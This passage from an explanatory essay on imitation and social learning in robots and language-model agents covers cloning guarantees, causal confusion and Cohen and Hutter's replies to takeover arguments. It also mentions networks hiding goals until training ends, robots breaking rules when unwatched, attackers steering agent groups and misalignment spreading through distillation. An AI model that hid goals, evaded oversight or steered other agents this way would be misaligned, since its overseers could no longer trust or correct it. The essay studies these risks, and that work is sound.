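where *n* is the number of demonstrations, *R* is the highest total reward a run can earn, and |Π| is the number of policies that training chooses among. The length of the task doesn't appear. With a million candidate policies, 500 demonstrations, *R* = 1 and *δ* = 0.05, the loss is at most 0.28, whether clearing a table takes a hundred steps or a thousand. If the robot can earn a point at every step, *R* grows with the length of the task, so the loss can grow in proportion to *T*, but not to its square.

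The proof compares whole runs instead of single steps. The clone loses nothing on a run where it agrees with the demonstrator throughout, and at most *R* on a run where it departs from the demonstrator, however many mistakes follow. The two act identically until they first disagree, so the chance of a disagreement is the same whichever is in control. Because the training formula uses logarithms, adding up the scores for each step is the same as scoring the probability of the whole run, so training directly reduces the chance of any departure.

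This result has three main conditions:

- The candidate policies must include the demonstrator's own policy.
- The clone must use the same network at every step, as nearly all practical systems do, so that each step of a demonstration helps it learn the others.
- The demonstrator must always respond in the same way to the same situation. If the demonstrator's behaviour varies, halving the loss can take four times as many demonstrations instead of twice as many, and in the worst case the square of *T* returns.

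Under these conditions, Foster and colleagues prove that no method of asking for corrections can do better in general. In their experiments, lengthening the task hardly affected clones of a simulated walker, and slightly improved clones that played an Atari game. But clones that had to close a series of brackets in the right order got worse as the series grew, apparently because longer series required a more complicated policy.

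The demonstrators in these experiments were neural networks, and each clone had the same architecture as its demonstrator, so the first condition held by design. It wouldn't hold in the canteen, where the worker hears a glass rattle and feels the weight of a tray, while the robot has only camera images and the position of its arm. No policy based on those inputs can match the worker exactly, and Foster and colleagues show that under one common measure of this mismatch, the resulting loss can again grow with the length of the task. They also expect corrections to help in practice on some problems. For example, a worker's first move might be hard to copy while the recovery from a bad first move is easy, and corrections let the robot learn the recovery instead. The 2024 result removes a general objection to cloning, but a robot that learns from people may still do worse as tasks get longer.

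### Copying the wrong cue

A clone can also match the recordings closely and still have learned the wrong rule. Suppose the worker repeats the previous command in 95% of recorded steps, because most movements take many steps to complete. A policy that always repeats the last command is then right 95% of the time, and wrong only when the worker starts, stops or turns. If the robot runs this policy from a standstill, it will never move.

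Researchers call this *causal confusion*. The policy relies on something that accompanies the demonstrator's actions but doesn't cause them. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls the repeated-command case the copycat problem and describes it as widespread. Causal confusion is particularly bad for control because ordinary tests don't detect it. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues point out in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023) that a confused policy makes few errors on recorded data but performs badly when it runs on its own.

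Most remedies need something beyond the recordings. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019) proposes training policies that rely on different sets of cues, then intervening in the environment to find out which set is right. It tested this remedy on simplified problems. Pfrommer and colleagues vary only the state in which each run begins, which designers can usually control. They prove that under certain assumptions their method never hides a cue the demonstrator uses, and they applied it to two simple simulated machines. *GABRIL* (2025) uses records of where people look. If the worker watches the glasses and ignores the indicator light on the robot's arm, training can push the network to do the same. This improved an earlier method that hides whole objects at random during training. Gaze seems promising because it is easy to record, but it can't help with cues the worker hears or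 feels.

### An imitator that asks before it acts

DAgger's corrections come after the robot has gone wrong. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, describe an imitator that asks for help beforehand. They want it to work in a world that never resets, such as that of a driver with only one car to crash. It keeps many models of the demonstrator and acts by itself only as far as they agree:

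1. The imitator starts with a list of possible demonstrators. Each is a policy with a prior weight, and the weights add up to 1.
2. Whenever the real demonstrator acts, the imitator raises the weight of the models that made this action probable and lowers the weight of the others. It doesn't learn from its own actions.
3. It keeps each model whose weight is at least *α* times the combined weight of that model and all heavier ones. A smaller *α* keeps more models.
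4. For each possible action, it finds the lowest probability that any kept model gives, and takes the action with that probability.
5. With whatever probability is left over, it asks the demonstrator to choose.

Suppose the canteen robot finds a lit candle on a table and has kept two models of the worker.

| Action | Model A | Model B | Robot's own choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear around the candle | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
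| Wait | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Blow the candle out | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Ask the worker | – | – | 0.5 |

If model A is correct, the worker never blows out candles, and neither does the robot. Even without knowing which model is correct, the robot won't choose any action by itself more often than the worker would, as long as the correct model is among those kept.

Cohen and colleagues prove that the questions become rarer. If *θ* is the probability of asking at a given step, |A| is the number of possible actions and *w* is the prior weight of the correct model, then

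E[Σ *θ*³] ≤ |A| × (24/*w* + 12) / *α*³

where the sum runs over all steps, for ever. The sum can be finite only if *θ* shrinks towards zero, although the imitator may never stop asking completely. They also prove that the correct model stays among those kept for ever with probability at least 1 − *α*/*w*. While it does, events that would be very unlikely with the demonstrator in charge also remain unlikely with the imitator in charge. This matters because most disasters are events that careful people have made very rare.

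In a small simulation, a travel agent recommended restaurants to three fussy clients by setting four features, such as whether the restaurant had a Michelin star. The imitator had to work out the agent's habits from 3¹² = 531,441 possibilities. A client with strong evidence that the recommendations didn't follow their tastes would quit. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, the imitator asked for help about 487 times per run, and no client quit. Clients needed a recommendation on about three-eighths of the steps, so the imitator asked for help with roughly one recommendation in 25.

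The proofs guarantee far less than this. If all the possibilities start out equally likely, the formula limits the sum of *θ*³ in the simulation to about 2 × 10⁵⁰, but the sum could never exceed the number of steps anyway. The guarantee about rare events is just as loose. With two possible actions, *w* = 0.5, *α* = 0.1 and only 100 steps, it gives a limit below 1 only for events that the demonstrator has a probability of less than about 10⁻⁴⁶¹ of causing. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the dependence on *w* is a weakness and don't know whether it can be improved. The theorems show that an imitator can in principle inherit a demonstrator's caution, but an engineer couldn't use them to certify a robot.

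The proofs also assume that the list of models includes the real demonstrator, which Cohen and colleagues concede is often unrealistic. Designers have to set *α* well below *w* without knowing *w*. The guarantee about rare events holds only if the world responds the same way whether the robot or the worker chose the action. The worker also has to be available whenever the robot asks, and an answer that takes half a minute would come too late if a pot were already tipping.

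The idea of handing over control when unsure doesn't depend on the proofs. Cohen and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which an imitator became more robust by handing over control when several trained networks disagreed. But networks trained on the same recordings can all learn the same wrong cue. If they all learned to repeat the previous command, they would agree, and the imitator would never hand over control.

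### When the robot cannot do what the person does

An exact copy of the worker would clear tables only as well as the worker does. In *Against mimicry*, Paul Christiano suggests avoiding this limit by giving the demonstrator an AI assistant. One AI could handle the basic movements while a person directs it, and a second AI could learn to imitate the two together. This could improve the work, but some of the behaviour the second AI copies would then come from a machine, so designers could no longer count on the second AI to do only what a person would do.

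Christiano sees the appeal of a machine that copies its user. Such a machine "never does anything you wouldn't do", so it won't plot to take over the world unless its user would. His main objection is that most machines can't copy a person exactly, and an inexact copy can be much worse than it sounds. Suppose a person stacks blocks successfully 95% of the time, in about three seconds, and knocks the pile over the other 5%. A robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock them over just as the person does.

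The person never stacks the blocks slowly, so a robot that always does so never matches them. A robot that always knocks the pile over matches the person 5% of the time, so failing every time counts as the best imitation by this measure and by several others that researchers commonly use. But people want the robot to stack the blocks slowly.

This is an extreme case of the mismatch that breaks the first condition in Foster and colleagues' result. A real clone copies individual commands, so it might not settle on failing every time. But Christiano's example shows that the behaviour "as close as possible to the person" can be one nobody wants, and that it depends on how designers measure closeness. Asking for help wouldn't solve this either, because the worker can't show the robot how to stack slowly without changing how they work. Christiano's fallback is to have the robot maximise a score,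 either for achieving the person's goal or for how well a human rater thinks it has reproduced the intended behaviour. This again gives the robot a score to exploit, which copying was supposed to avoid.

### Predicting a clever person

Copying someone involves predicting what they will do, and the prediction can take more ability than the action did. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), Yudkowsky argues that predicting the next word of internet text can be harder than being the cleverest person who wrote any of it. He gives the example of a list in which each entry contains the product of two prime numbers, followed by the primes. The writer can choose 53 and 61 and multiply them to get 3,233. A machine that has seen only 3,233 has to factor it to predict what comes next, and for large primes, factoring is far harder than multiplying. Yudkowsky concludes that a system trained on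 this task could become more intelligent than the people it predicts, and that it would be surprising if the system thought as they do.

He is right that the task isn't capped at human ability, but this doesn't establish what a trained system will do. A commenter on the post argued that people use "GPT" to mean two different things, one of which should be called a "simulator" because repeatedly sampling from its predictions produces behaviour like that in its training data. A machine could need superhuman ability to predict what a canteen worker will do and still only clear tables as the worker would. The danger is that the ability might be used for some other purpose.

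*Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) responds to six arguments that an advanced imitator of people would cause human extinction. Cohen and Hutter argue that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would accept human extinction if they did. An imitator that took control and let everyone die would therefore be imitating people very badly, and training pushes it to imitate them well.

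Three of the arguments they reject concern machinery inside the imitator:

- Good prediction requires choosing what to think about, so the imitator might contain a part that pursues accuracy as a goal and seeks power over people to achieve it. Cohen and Hutter reply that this part's choices have only ever affected a computation. It would need a more complicated model of the world to see that they could affect anything outside, and it would gain nothing from that model while making predictions.
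- An imitator that can simulate a person making plans must contain something that can plan, which might start planning for itself. They reply that people plan in a limited and rather lazy way, and that working out a plan isn't the same as carrying it out. A simulated plan to manufacture computers produces no computers unless something sends the emails and pays the bills.
- Training might produce a network with a goal of its own, which imitates people well only until training ends. They reply that during training, the part with the goal would have nothing useful to do except approve the output of the part that imitates people. Since "a rock could do that", training should put those connections to better use. They admit that this isn't conclusive.

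The reply about planning is persuasive for an imitator that works well. If someone connects it to a real email account, it will send real emails, but they will be ones that the person it imitates might have sent. The other replies depend on which internal structures are simple or useful in training. Cohen and Hutter support these replies with reasoning, not experiments, and the same is true of most of the arguments they reject.

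Their historical premise is weaker than it looks. Nobody has taken over the world, but nobody has been able to, so there is no record of anyone who could have and chose not to. Thousands of fast copies of one person could be in a position that no demonstrator has been in, and their behaviour there would depend on how the network generalises, as the canteen robot's does when it first sees a candle. The conclusion also concerns only extinction, and a robot that perfectly imitates a careless or dishonest worker can still do a great deal of harm. The conclusion applies only to pure imitators, not to systems that go on to learn from reward while staying close to an imitator, which *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) examines.

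### Copying actions or inferring goals

Inverse reinforcement learning, which Sarma and Hay wanted to use to refine a machine's model of human values, can start from the same demonstrations as cloning. It looks for a reward that would explain the worker's commands, and the robot then plans to obtain that reward. Suppose the worker always carries plates along the left-hand wall because a loose tile makes the shorter route dangerous. A clone will probably keep to the wall even after someone repairs the tile. A robot that has correctly inferred the goal, to deliver plates quickly without dropping them, will switch to the shorter route. It would also stack Christiano's blocks slowly, and it could outperform the worker.

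But the demonstrations rarely single out one goal. The worker may have taken that route to avoid the tile, to stay away from customers, or to keep close to the wall. A robot that infers the wrong goal will pursue it competently and may do things that nobody demonstrated, so its designers can no longer predict its behaviour just by watching the worker.

Learned rewards can also depend on the wrong cues. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes a study in which robots learned rewards for three tasks from people's choices between pairs of runs. Causal confusion occurred even with many choices. A clone with the same fault might stand still beside a dirty table, while a robot that planned for a faulty reward would seek out whatever that reward incorrectly scored as a clean table.

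## Learning from other agents in a shared environment

Cloning and inverse reinforcement learning usually start from demonstrations collected for the purpose. A new robot in a busy canteen could instead learn by watching the robots and people already working there. Social learning gives the robot less information than cloning does. It sees another robot's arm move, but not that robot's camera images or motor commands, and nobody labels the right action. It has to work out which of its own movements would have the same effect, whom to follow, and when to try something for itself.

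### Why ordinary learners ignore experts

In *Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ndousse, Eck and colleagues (2020) tested whether agents would learn from experts around them if their only reward came from the task. In their game, Goal Cycle, an agent moves around a grid with three identical goal tiles and has to keep visiting them in a hidden order. It earns one point for the first tile and for each later tile in the right order, and loses 1.5 points for a wrong tile. After the first tile, a random guess is right half the time, so it is worth 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 1.5 = −0.25 points on average. Agents that trained alone learned to touch one tile and stop.

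The researchers then added experts they had trained by gradually raising the penalty. Each agent's colour changed from red to blue as it earned points and went back to red after a mistake, so a novice could see which agents were doing well. Ordinary learners still stopped after one tile.

Ndousse and colleagues explain why with a simpler example, in which an agent has to fetch a key and open a door to reach a goal. A common form of reinforcement learning changes the policy in proportion to

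Σ *R*ₜ × ∇ log π(*a*ₜ | *s*ₜ)

where *R*ₜ is the reward the agent collects after step *t*, and the second factor is the change to the network that would make the action it took more likely. Suppose a novice watches an expert open the door but never reaches the goal itself. Then *R*ₜ is zero at every step, the whole sum is zero, and the novice learns nothing from what it saw. Methods that estimate the value of each action have a similar problem. After many attempts without reward, they predict zero everywhere, and a prediction of zero for the open door produces no error to learn from.

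The remedy was to also train the network to predict its next observation from its current observation and its own action. If an expert unexpectedly opens a door, the prediction is wrong, and the network can learn from the error even without a reward. To predict well, it also has to anticipate what the experts will do. This task doesn't reward copying them, and an agent that gets little reward from following an expert can learn to stop.

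Most agents trained with both this task and experts ended up scoring higher than the experts, although some runs failed completely. The successful agents waited while an expert found the right order and incurred the penalties, then followed the expert. With less skilled experts, the novices still beat agents trained alone, but only one run in five did better than the experts.

Ndousse and colleagues then moved the agents, without further training, to three new environments with new experts: a four-tile version of the game, a set of four rooms, and a maze. The social learners did better than agents trained alone or by imitation learning. In all three environments, the imitators did worse than the experts they had copied, and those experts lost many points in the four-tile game. Unlike the imitators, which had learned how to behave in one game, the social learners had learned to look for an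 expert.

The colours made it easier to choose whom to learn from than it would be in a canteen, because they showed accurately how well each agent was doing, and the experts had the same goal as the novices. In a canteen, a skilled person may have a different goal, such as stealing from the till.

Some social learners also came to depend on experts. After about 500,000 episodes, one agent was still improving when experts were present but getting worse on its own, because it had stopped exploring without them. When the researchers switched it to 75% solo training and 25% training with experts, it kept its ability to perform both with experts and alone. It even did better alone than agents that had only trained alone.

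### Remembering after the expert leaves

Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2023), in *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission*, trained agents at Google DeepMind to continue a task after the expert demonstrating it had left. In a simulated 3D world with hills and obstacles, the agents had to visit coloured spheres in a hidden order, gaining a point for each correct sphere and losing one for each wrong one. The order could run in either direction, so a random order of *n* spheres was correct with probability 2/(*n* − 1)!, which is 1/3 for four spheres and 1/12 for five.

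Their training had five ingredients:

- a memory of what the agent has seen during the episode;
- an expert, in this case a scripted bot that knew the order;
- *expert dropout*, which makes the expert appear and disappear during an episode, so that the agent gains by remembering;
- a second task, used only in training, of predicting where the expert is;
- worlds that become harder as the agent improves.

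Agents that lacked the memory, the expert or the prediction task scored nothing. Agents trained without dropout could follow the expert but couldn't continue after it left.

To measure how much an agent gets from an expert, Bhoopchand and colleagues compare its scores with the expert there throughout (*A*_full), there for the first half (*A*_half), and absent (*A*_solo). If *E* is the expert's own score, transmission is

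½ × (*A*_full − *A*_solo)/*E* + ½ × (*A*_half − *A*_solo)/*E*

For an expert that scores 20, three idealised agents would compare like this:

| Agent | Expert throughout | Expert for first half | No expert | Transmission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solves the task alone | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Follows but forgets | 20 | 10 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Follows and remembers | 20 | 20 | 0 | 1 |

In a small world that never got harder, agents went through all three stages during training. Transmission rose to 0.75 as they learned to follow the expert, then towards 1 as they learned to remember. It then fell towards 0 because they had learned to find the order by experiment. Agents that never met an expert didn't learn to do this, and learned to avoid the spheres altogether. Making the worlds harder kept agents using the expert, so designers have some influence over how dependent an agent remains.

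*Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), an earlier account of the same work, reports a transmission score of 0.85 for new four-sphere tasks in empty worlds. The expert in these tasks was a recorded human player, always the same member of the team. The agents could still recall the route until random noise in the expert's movements exceeded 30%, although they had never trained with a noisy expert. In a separate test of 1,000 trials, the expert demonstrated one of two equally rewarding directions, and every circuit the agent completed went the same way. An observer could therefore predict the agent's direction from the expert's demonstration.

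The agents copied a bad expert just as faithfully. When the bot visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agents followed it and kept repeating the mistake after it left, although they lost points by doing so. The experts in training had been almost perfect, so the agents had never needed to distinguish following an expert from earning points. Bhoopchand and colleagues suggest training with a variety of experts, including clumsy ones and ones with different aims, so that agents learn whose behaviour to use.

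They also found a unit in the agent's memory whose activity showed whether an expert was present. A supervisor could use such a unit to check whether a robot had noticed a demonstrator, but not whether the robot was right to trust that demonstrator.

### Improving on the previous generation

If agents can learn from an expert and then improve on it, they can become the experts for the next generation. In *Artificial Generational Intelligence*, Cook, Lu and colleagues (2024) tested whether skills would accumulate this way. In one version, each generation was a new set of networks trained from random weights alongside the previous generation. In the other, every generation had the same trained weights, and only the agents' memories of the current task differed. Newcomers saw their predecessors less often with each attempt at a task. With four attempts, the chance of seeing them at any moment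 was 1, 2/3, 1/3 and then 0, so newcomers made the last attempt alone.

The tasks were to guess a hidden sequence of digits, to visit goals in a hidden sequence, and to find a short route through cities whose positions the agents could not fully observe. In all three, several generations did better than one agent with the same total experience. When each generation trained new weights on the digit task, agents with a single generation of predecessors beat an agent that had trained alone for as long as five generations. Cook and colleagues attribute this to the lone agent settling too early on what it learned first. A new agent starts afresh, so it can learn what is useful from its predecessors without being stuck with their habits. Gains on the route-finding task were smaller after the second generation.

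In the version that relied on memory, agents first practised with an artificial expert that had access to the answers. When this expert was too accurate, later generations did worse at the digit task because the agents relied on it and didn't learn to explore. An expert that was too random didn't teach them to follow. The best teachers in these experiments made some mistakes, which is a problem for designers who want every demonstration to be safe.

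Accumulation also weakens one of the main safety arguments for copying, which is that a copier does only what its demonstrator would do. The later generations did better because they did things nobody had shown them. In a canteen, the first robots might copy careful workers, but the tenth generation might clear tables in a much faster way that no worker would have considered. If the score used to pick each generation's demonstrators left out some kind of harm, every generation would have another chance to find a way of raising its score by causing that harm.

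### Rogers's paradox

In 1988 the anthropologist Alan Rogers found that copying could leave a population no better off, even though it seems to spare agents the effort of learning for themselves. *Group Coordination Catalyzes Individual and Cultural Intelligence* describes his simulations, in which some agents learned for themselves at a constant payoff and the rest imitated. Imitators did well while they were rare and badly once most agents were imitating each other. The population settled on a mixture of the two that did no better than individual learners alone.

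Suppose that knowing the best way to clear tables is worth 10 points, and that working it out costs 4. An individual learner always earns 6. A copier pays nothing and copies a random member of the previous generation, but there is a 10% chance that the canteen has changed since then and made the old method worthless. If *p* is the share of copiers, the chance *q* that a copied method works is

*q* = 0.9 × [(1 − *p*) + *pq*]

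because the model was either an individual learner, who was certainly right at the time, or another copier, who was right with probability *q*.

| Share of copiers | Copier's payoff (10*q*) | Individual learner's payoff | Population average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 9.0 | 6 | 6.0 |
| Half | 8.2 | 6 | 7.1 |
| Five-sixths | 6.0 | 6 | 6.0 |
| 95% | 3.1 | 6 | 3.2 |

When no agent copies, each earns 6. Agents gain by switching to copying as long as copiers earn more than that, so they keep switching until five-sixths of them are copiers and everyone earns 6 again. Average earnings are higher when only half of them copy. A designer in charge of a whole fleet could hold the share of copiers at half, but agents choosing for themselves would keep switching past that point.

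The usual reply is that sensible agents copy selectively. Suppose every robot tries the copied method first and works out its own only if the copied one fails. Then every robot ends up with a method that works, and loses 4 points to learning only in the 10% of cases where the canteen has changed. The average payoff is 10 − 0.1 × 4 = 9.6, far better than the 6 from learning alone. This assumes that trying an outdated method is harmless. If it does 50 points of damage, for example because the canteen has replaced its plastic jugs with glass ones, the average falls by 5 to 4.6, and copying is worse than learning alone.

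Someone other than the learner can also choose which agent it learns from. In simulations from *When Should We Orchestrate Multiple Agents?* (2025), directing each learner to a specific agent greatly improved the population's performance and resolved the paradox. This gives whoever makes the assignments a great deal of responsibility.

*Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction* (2025) extends the model to people and AI systems that learn from each other, and includes the possibility that learning from AI makes people worse at learning for themselves. In the canteen, if people lost 6 points instead of 4 when working out a method because they lacked practice, individual learners would score only 4. Unselective copiers would then multiply until their score also fell to 4, and everyone would be worse off than before anyone copied.

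### Rules learned from punishment

Social learning could also teach a robot how to behave among people. Groups have many rules that nobody has written down, so designers cannot simply program them all in. *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (2018) points out that agents will often have to learn a group's rules and how they work in practice.

Agents can learn from others by noticing what they punish. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2020) used a simulated foraging game in which some berries were poisonous but took time to cause harm. The delay made it hard for reinforcement learning to connect the harm to the berry. A taboo on eating the poisonous berries helped, because other agents punished those that ate them, which provided a signal before the poison took effect.

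The researchers then added a pointless taboo against a harmless berry. Agents with both taboos learned to punish violations and obey taboos faster and more reliably than agents with only the useful one, and partway through training they were also better off. A likely reason is that the second taboo gave them more practice. If agents try a poisonous berry once a day and the harmless one four times a day, they get five chances a day to learn about punishment instead of one.

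Pointless rules may also help a group adapt. *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* proves that, in its model, groups with more of these rules get higher payoffs if the rules impose no burden. A newcomer can learn from such rules whether the group enforces its rules. A robot that sees a colleague scolded for putting forks in the spoon tray gets evidence that the canteen enforces its rules, without anyone having to break an important one.

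A robot that learns only from punishment can't tell which rules matter. It may treat a rule about where to put forks as just as binding as the rule against blocking the fire exit, even though in a fire someone might need it to drop the forks anywhere and clear the way. Punishment also depends on somebody noticing, so the robot could learn to break rules when nobody is watching, as Byrnes expected of a robot trained with a reward button.

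Norms also change. *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* warns that robots trained on examples of past behaviour, such as old children's stories, may perpetuate outdated norms. A robot that learns on the job could adapt faster. But in a canteen where robots outnumber people, much of the behaviour a new robot sees will be other robots following the old norms.

### Conventions among language models

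Groups can also settle on rules that nobody chose. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had 24 copies of a language model play a naming game. In each game, two agents drawn at random each picked a letter from a list of ten. They gained 100 points if they matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent remembered only its last five games, and its instructions didn't mention that it belonged to a larger group. With three of the four models tested, the whole group settled on one letter after about 15 rounds of many games each. The fourth and oldest model took longer. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement.

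Groups tended to settle on particular letters even when individual agents had no measurable preference. In one test with only the letters Q and M, agents running Llama 3.1 chose M 50.8% of the time in their first game and 48.7% in their second, neither significantly different from half. In their third game, they chose it 56.3% of the time. The agents responded differently to mirror-image histories. Those that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M next 84.8% of the time, while those with the opposite history chose Q only 45.1% of the time. Agents that later met these players saw M more often and adopted it too. A developer who tested one agent with an empty memory would have found no bias and failed to predict what the group would do.

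Once a group had agreed on a letter, Ashery and colleagues added agents that always used the other one. The whole group switched only if there were enough of these agents. The threshold depended on the model and on which letter the group had started with. For Llama 3 groups that started with the weaker letter, it was 2%, or one agent in a group of 48. With Llama 2, it could be as high as 67%. Groups running Llama 3.1 abandoned the weaker letter without any added agents. Earlier experiments with people had found a threshold of about 25%.

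The agents had no reason to care which letter won, so the experiment doesn't show that one determined agent could talk a group out of a safety rule. The models also date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may have very different thresholds. But the range of thresholds is still a concern, because a group that resists a large minority on one question may give way to a single agent on another. Ashery and colleagues suggest that attackers could exploit this by inserting messages that steer a group towards a particular norm, and they argue that developers should test groups as well as individual agents.

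Besides watching each other, language-model agents can learn by reading skills that other agents have written down as instructions or code. Skills spread faster this way than by watching, but so do mistakes. If a hundred agents each consult the same notes before 50 tasks a day, one wrong note can affect 5,000 tasks before anyone checks it at the end of the day. A wrong note may be easier to correct than a bad habit in a network's weights, because a supervisor can read and delete the note, whereas the habit may take retraining to remove. Deleting the note won't be enough if agents have already copied it into their own memories, or acted on it and taught others by example.

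### Safer trials and shared mistakes

The clearest benefit of social learning for control is that agents need fewer dangerous trials. A robot that sees a cook reach for a cloth before lifting a pan can learn that the handle is hot without burning anything. Ndousse's agents avoided penalties by waiting for an expert to find the right order, but the expert still incurred them. Social learning removes the danger only when somebody present already knows what to do. If the robot learns from a person who is also guessing, the danger moves from the robot to that person.

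Social learning can also make behaviour easier to correct. Bhoopchand's agents picked up a new route within one episode, with no change to their weights, so a canteen manager could show a similar robot a new route and expect it to follow. But anyone else in view could do the same. Designers who train a robot by behavioural cloning choose its demonstrators and can inspect every recording before training, whereas a social learner's teachers include whoever happens to be there, and they may not know that they are teaching. An agent that behaves well in a laboratory with careful people may therefore behave differently in a canteen where the staff are careless. This problem is separate from the hidden traits that one model can pass to another through harmless-looking data.

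Errors spread most easily when robots copy each other's choices without knowing the reasons for them. Suppose a hundred robots decide in turn which of two exits is safe, and each has a private sensor reading that is right 70% of the time. If the first two choose the same exit, the third should follow them even if its own reading disagrees, because two readings outweigh one. Every later robot is in the same position. The first two are both wrong 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3), and then all the others follow them to the wrong exit. If all hundred robots had pooled their readings before anyone moved, the majority would have been wrong less than once in 10,000 trials.

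*Cultural diversity and wisdom of crowds are mutually beneficial and evolutionarily stable* describes the same problem more generally. Many opinions are a good guide only if people form them independently, which happens less as people rely on each other. In the paper's model, individuals do better by listening to original opinions. Designers could imitate this by having some robots check things for themselves, or by having robots share what they observed as well as what they chose. Neither would help if all the robots had the same faulty sensor.

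Designers can also prevent social learning from changing some behaviours. A safety filter that slows a robot's arm near people will keep doing so even if every other robot in the canteen swings its arm freely. This works for hazards that designers can specify in advance, but a filter for arm speed won't stop robots from learning from one another to stack chairs at the fire exit.

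## What an agent picks up besides the skill it copies

When robots learn from one another to stack chairs at the fire exit, anyone watching can see the bad habit. Agents can also pick up habits and preferences unrelated to the skill they are learning, and people can't detect some of these by examining the examples the agents learn from.

### Children who copy too much

In *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children*, Horner and Whiten (2005) had 12 young chimpanzees and 16 children aged three and four watch a person get a reward out of a puzzle box. The person removed a bolt on top of the box and poked a stick into the hole beneath it, which achieved nothing because a barrier separated the hole from the reward. The person then opened a door at the front and pulled the reward out with the stick. One box was opaque and the other was identical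 but transparent, so learners could see the stick hitting the barrier. Half of each group started with the opaque box and half with the transparent one. The table gives the median share of each learner's pokes that went into the useless hole.

| Learners | Opaque box | Clear box |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees, opaque box first | 59% | 6% |
| Chimpanzees, clear box first | 8% | 0% |
| Children, opaque box first | 71% | 80% |
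| Children, clear box first | 80% | 75% |

The chimpanzees mostly skipped the useless step once they had seen that it was useless. The children copied it whether or not they had seen this, which psychologists call *over-imitation*. They did so even though the experimenter left the room during their turn and had told them to do whatever they thought necessary.

The children probably understood the box well enough. In an earlier experiment, three-year-olds left out useless actions when the demonstrator said "Oops" after them. Horner and Whiten suggest that children attend more to a demonstrator's actions than to their results, and that they assume repeated actions are deliberate. The groups were small and the chimpanzees were watching a member of another species, but the children and chimpanzees still learned different things from the same demonstration.

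A behavioural clone resembles the children because its training favours reproducing every recorded command. If the canteen worker taps each tray twice before lifting it, the robot will too. Designers can at least see the tapping in the recordings and remove it.

### A preference hidden in lists of numbers

Developers often train one language model, the *student*, on the output of another, the *teacher*. This is called *distillation*. Alex Cloud and colleagues (2025) reported in *Subliminal Learning* that a student can acquire a teacher's traits from data that seem unrelated to them. Their best-known experiment went like this:

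1. Instruct a language model to love owls. This model is the teacher.
2. Ask the teacher to continue lists of numbers.
3. Throw away every answer that contains anything except numbers in the right format.
4. Take a copy of the original model and *fine-tune* it (train it further) on the remaining lists, without the instruction about owls.
5. Ask this student to name its favourite animal.

The student developed a stronger preference for owls, although it had trained only on numbers. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) note in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that the effect also occurs when the teacher writes code or step-by-step reasoning. Cloud and colleagues found that the effect extends to misaligned behaviour, which conflicts with what developers intend. A student could therefore inherit misalignment from a dataset that contains no misaligned answers.

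Later experiments show how large the effect can be. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) used Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, and 10,000 lists per dataset. The original model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. Students of a teacher that favored wolves mentioned them in up to 50.4% of answers with the model's default opening instruction, and in up to 97.9% with a different one. But results vary between laboratories. Nief and colleagues found no effect in Llama 3.1, whereas in Hadley and Gultepe's *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), Llama 3.1 students chose the teacher's animal almost every time.

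Training on any numbers might change a model's answers, so a fair test needs control students that learned from a teacher without the trait. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) includes such controls for Pythia-160M, a small open model. When teacher and student came from the same model, 97% of students were more likely to name the teacher's animal than any control student was.

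### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about teachers and students that start with identical weights. The teacher takes a small training step that strengthens a trait, which changes its weights by Δ_T. The student then takes a small step that brings its outputs closer to the teacher's, on any inputs at all, and this changes its weights by Δ_S. If training measures closeness by squared error, then

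Δ_S · Δ_T ≈ *η*‖*J*Δ_T‖² ≥ 0

where *J* records how strongly each output responds to each weight, and *η* is the size of the student's step. A square is never negative, so the student's step can't point away from the teacher's. To a first approximation, imitating the teacher on numbers can't make the student less like it on owls.

A toy network with two weights, both starting at 0, shows how this works. Its answer to a number question is *w*₁ + *w*₂, and its owl score, which measures its preference for owls, is *w*₁ + 2*w*₂. Training on owls moves the teacher's weights to 0.1 and 0.2, so its owl score becomes 0.5 and its number becomes 0.3. A student that also starts with both weights at 0 trains only to match the teacher's number. With *η* at 0.5, its first step raises each weight by 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, so its owl score rises to 0.45. If the student instead starts with weights of 1 and 0,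 its number is 1, which is above the teacher's 0.3, so the same training lowers each weight by 0.35. Its owl score then falls from 1 to −0.05.

*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that the theorem covers only the student's first training step near the starting weights it shares with the teacher, while real training takes thousands of steps. Kitkana and Arora (2026) studied the later steps in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*. They used a small network with ten outputs for the ten digits and three spare outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learned to classify handwritten digits. The student, which had the same starting weights, trained only to match the teacher's three spare outputs on images of random noise. It then classified an average of 55% of real digits correctly, compared with 10% for guessing.

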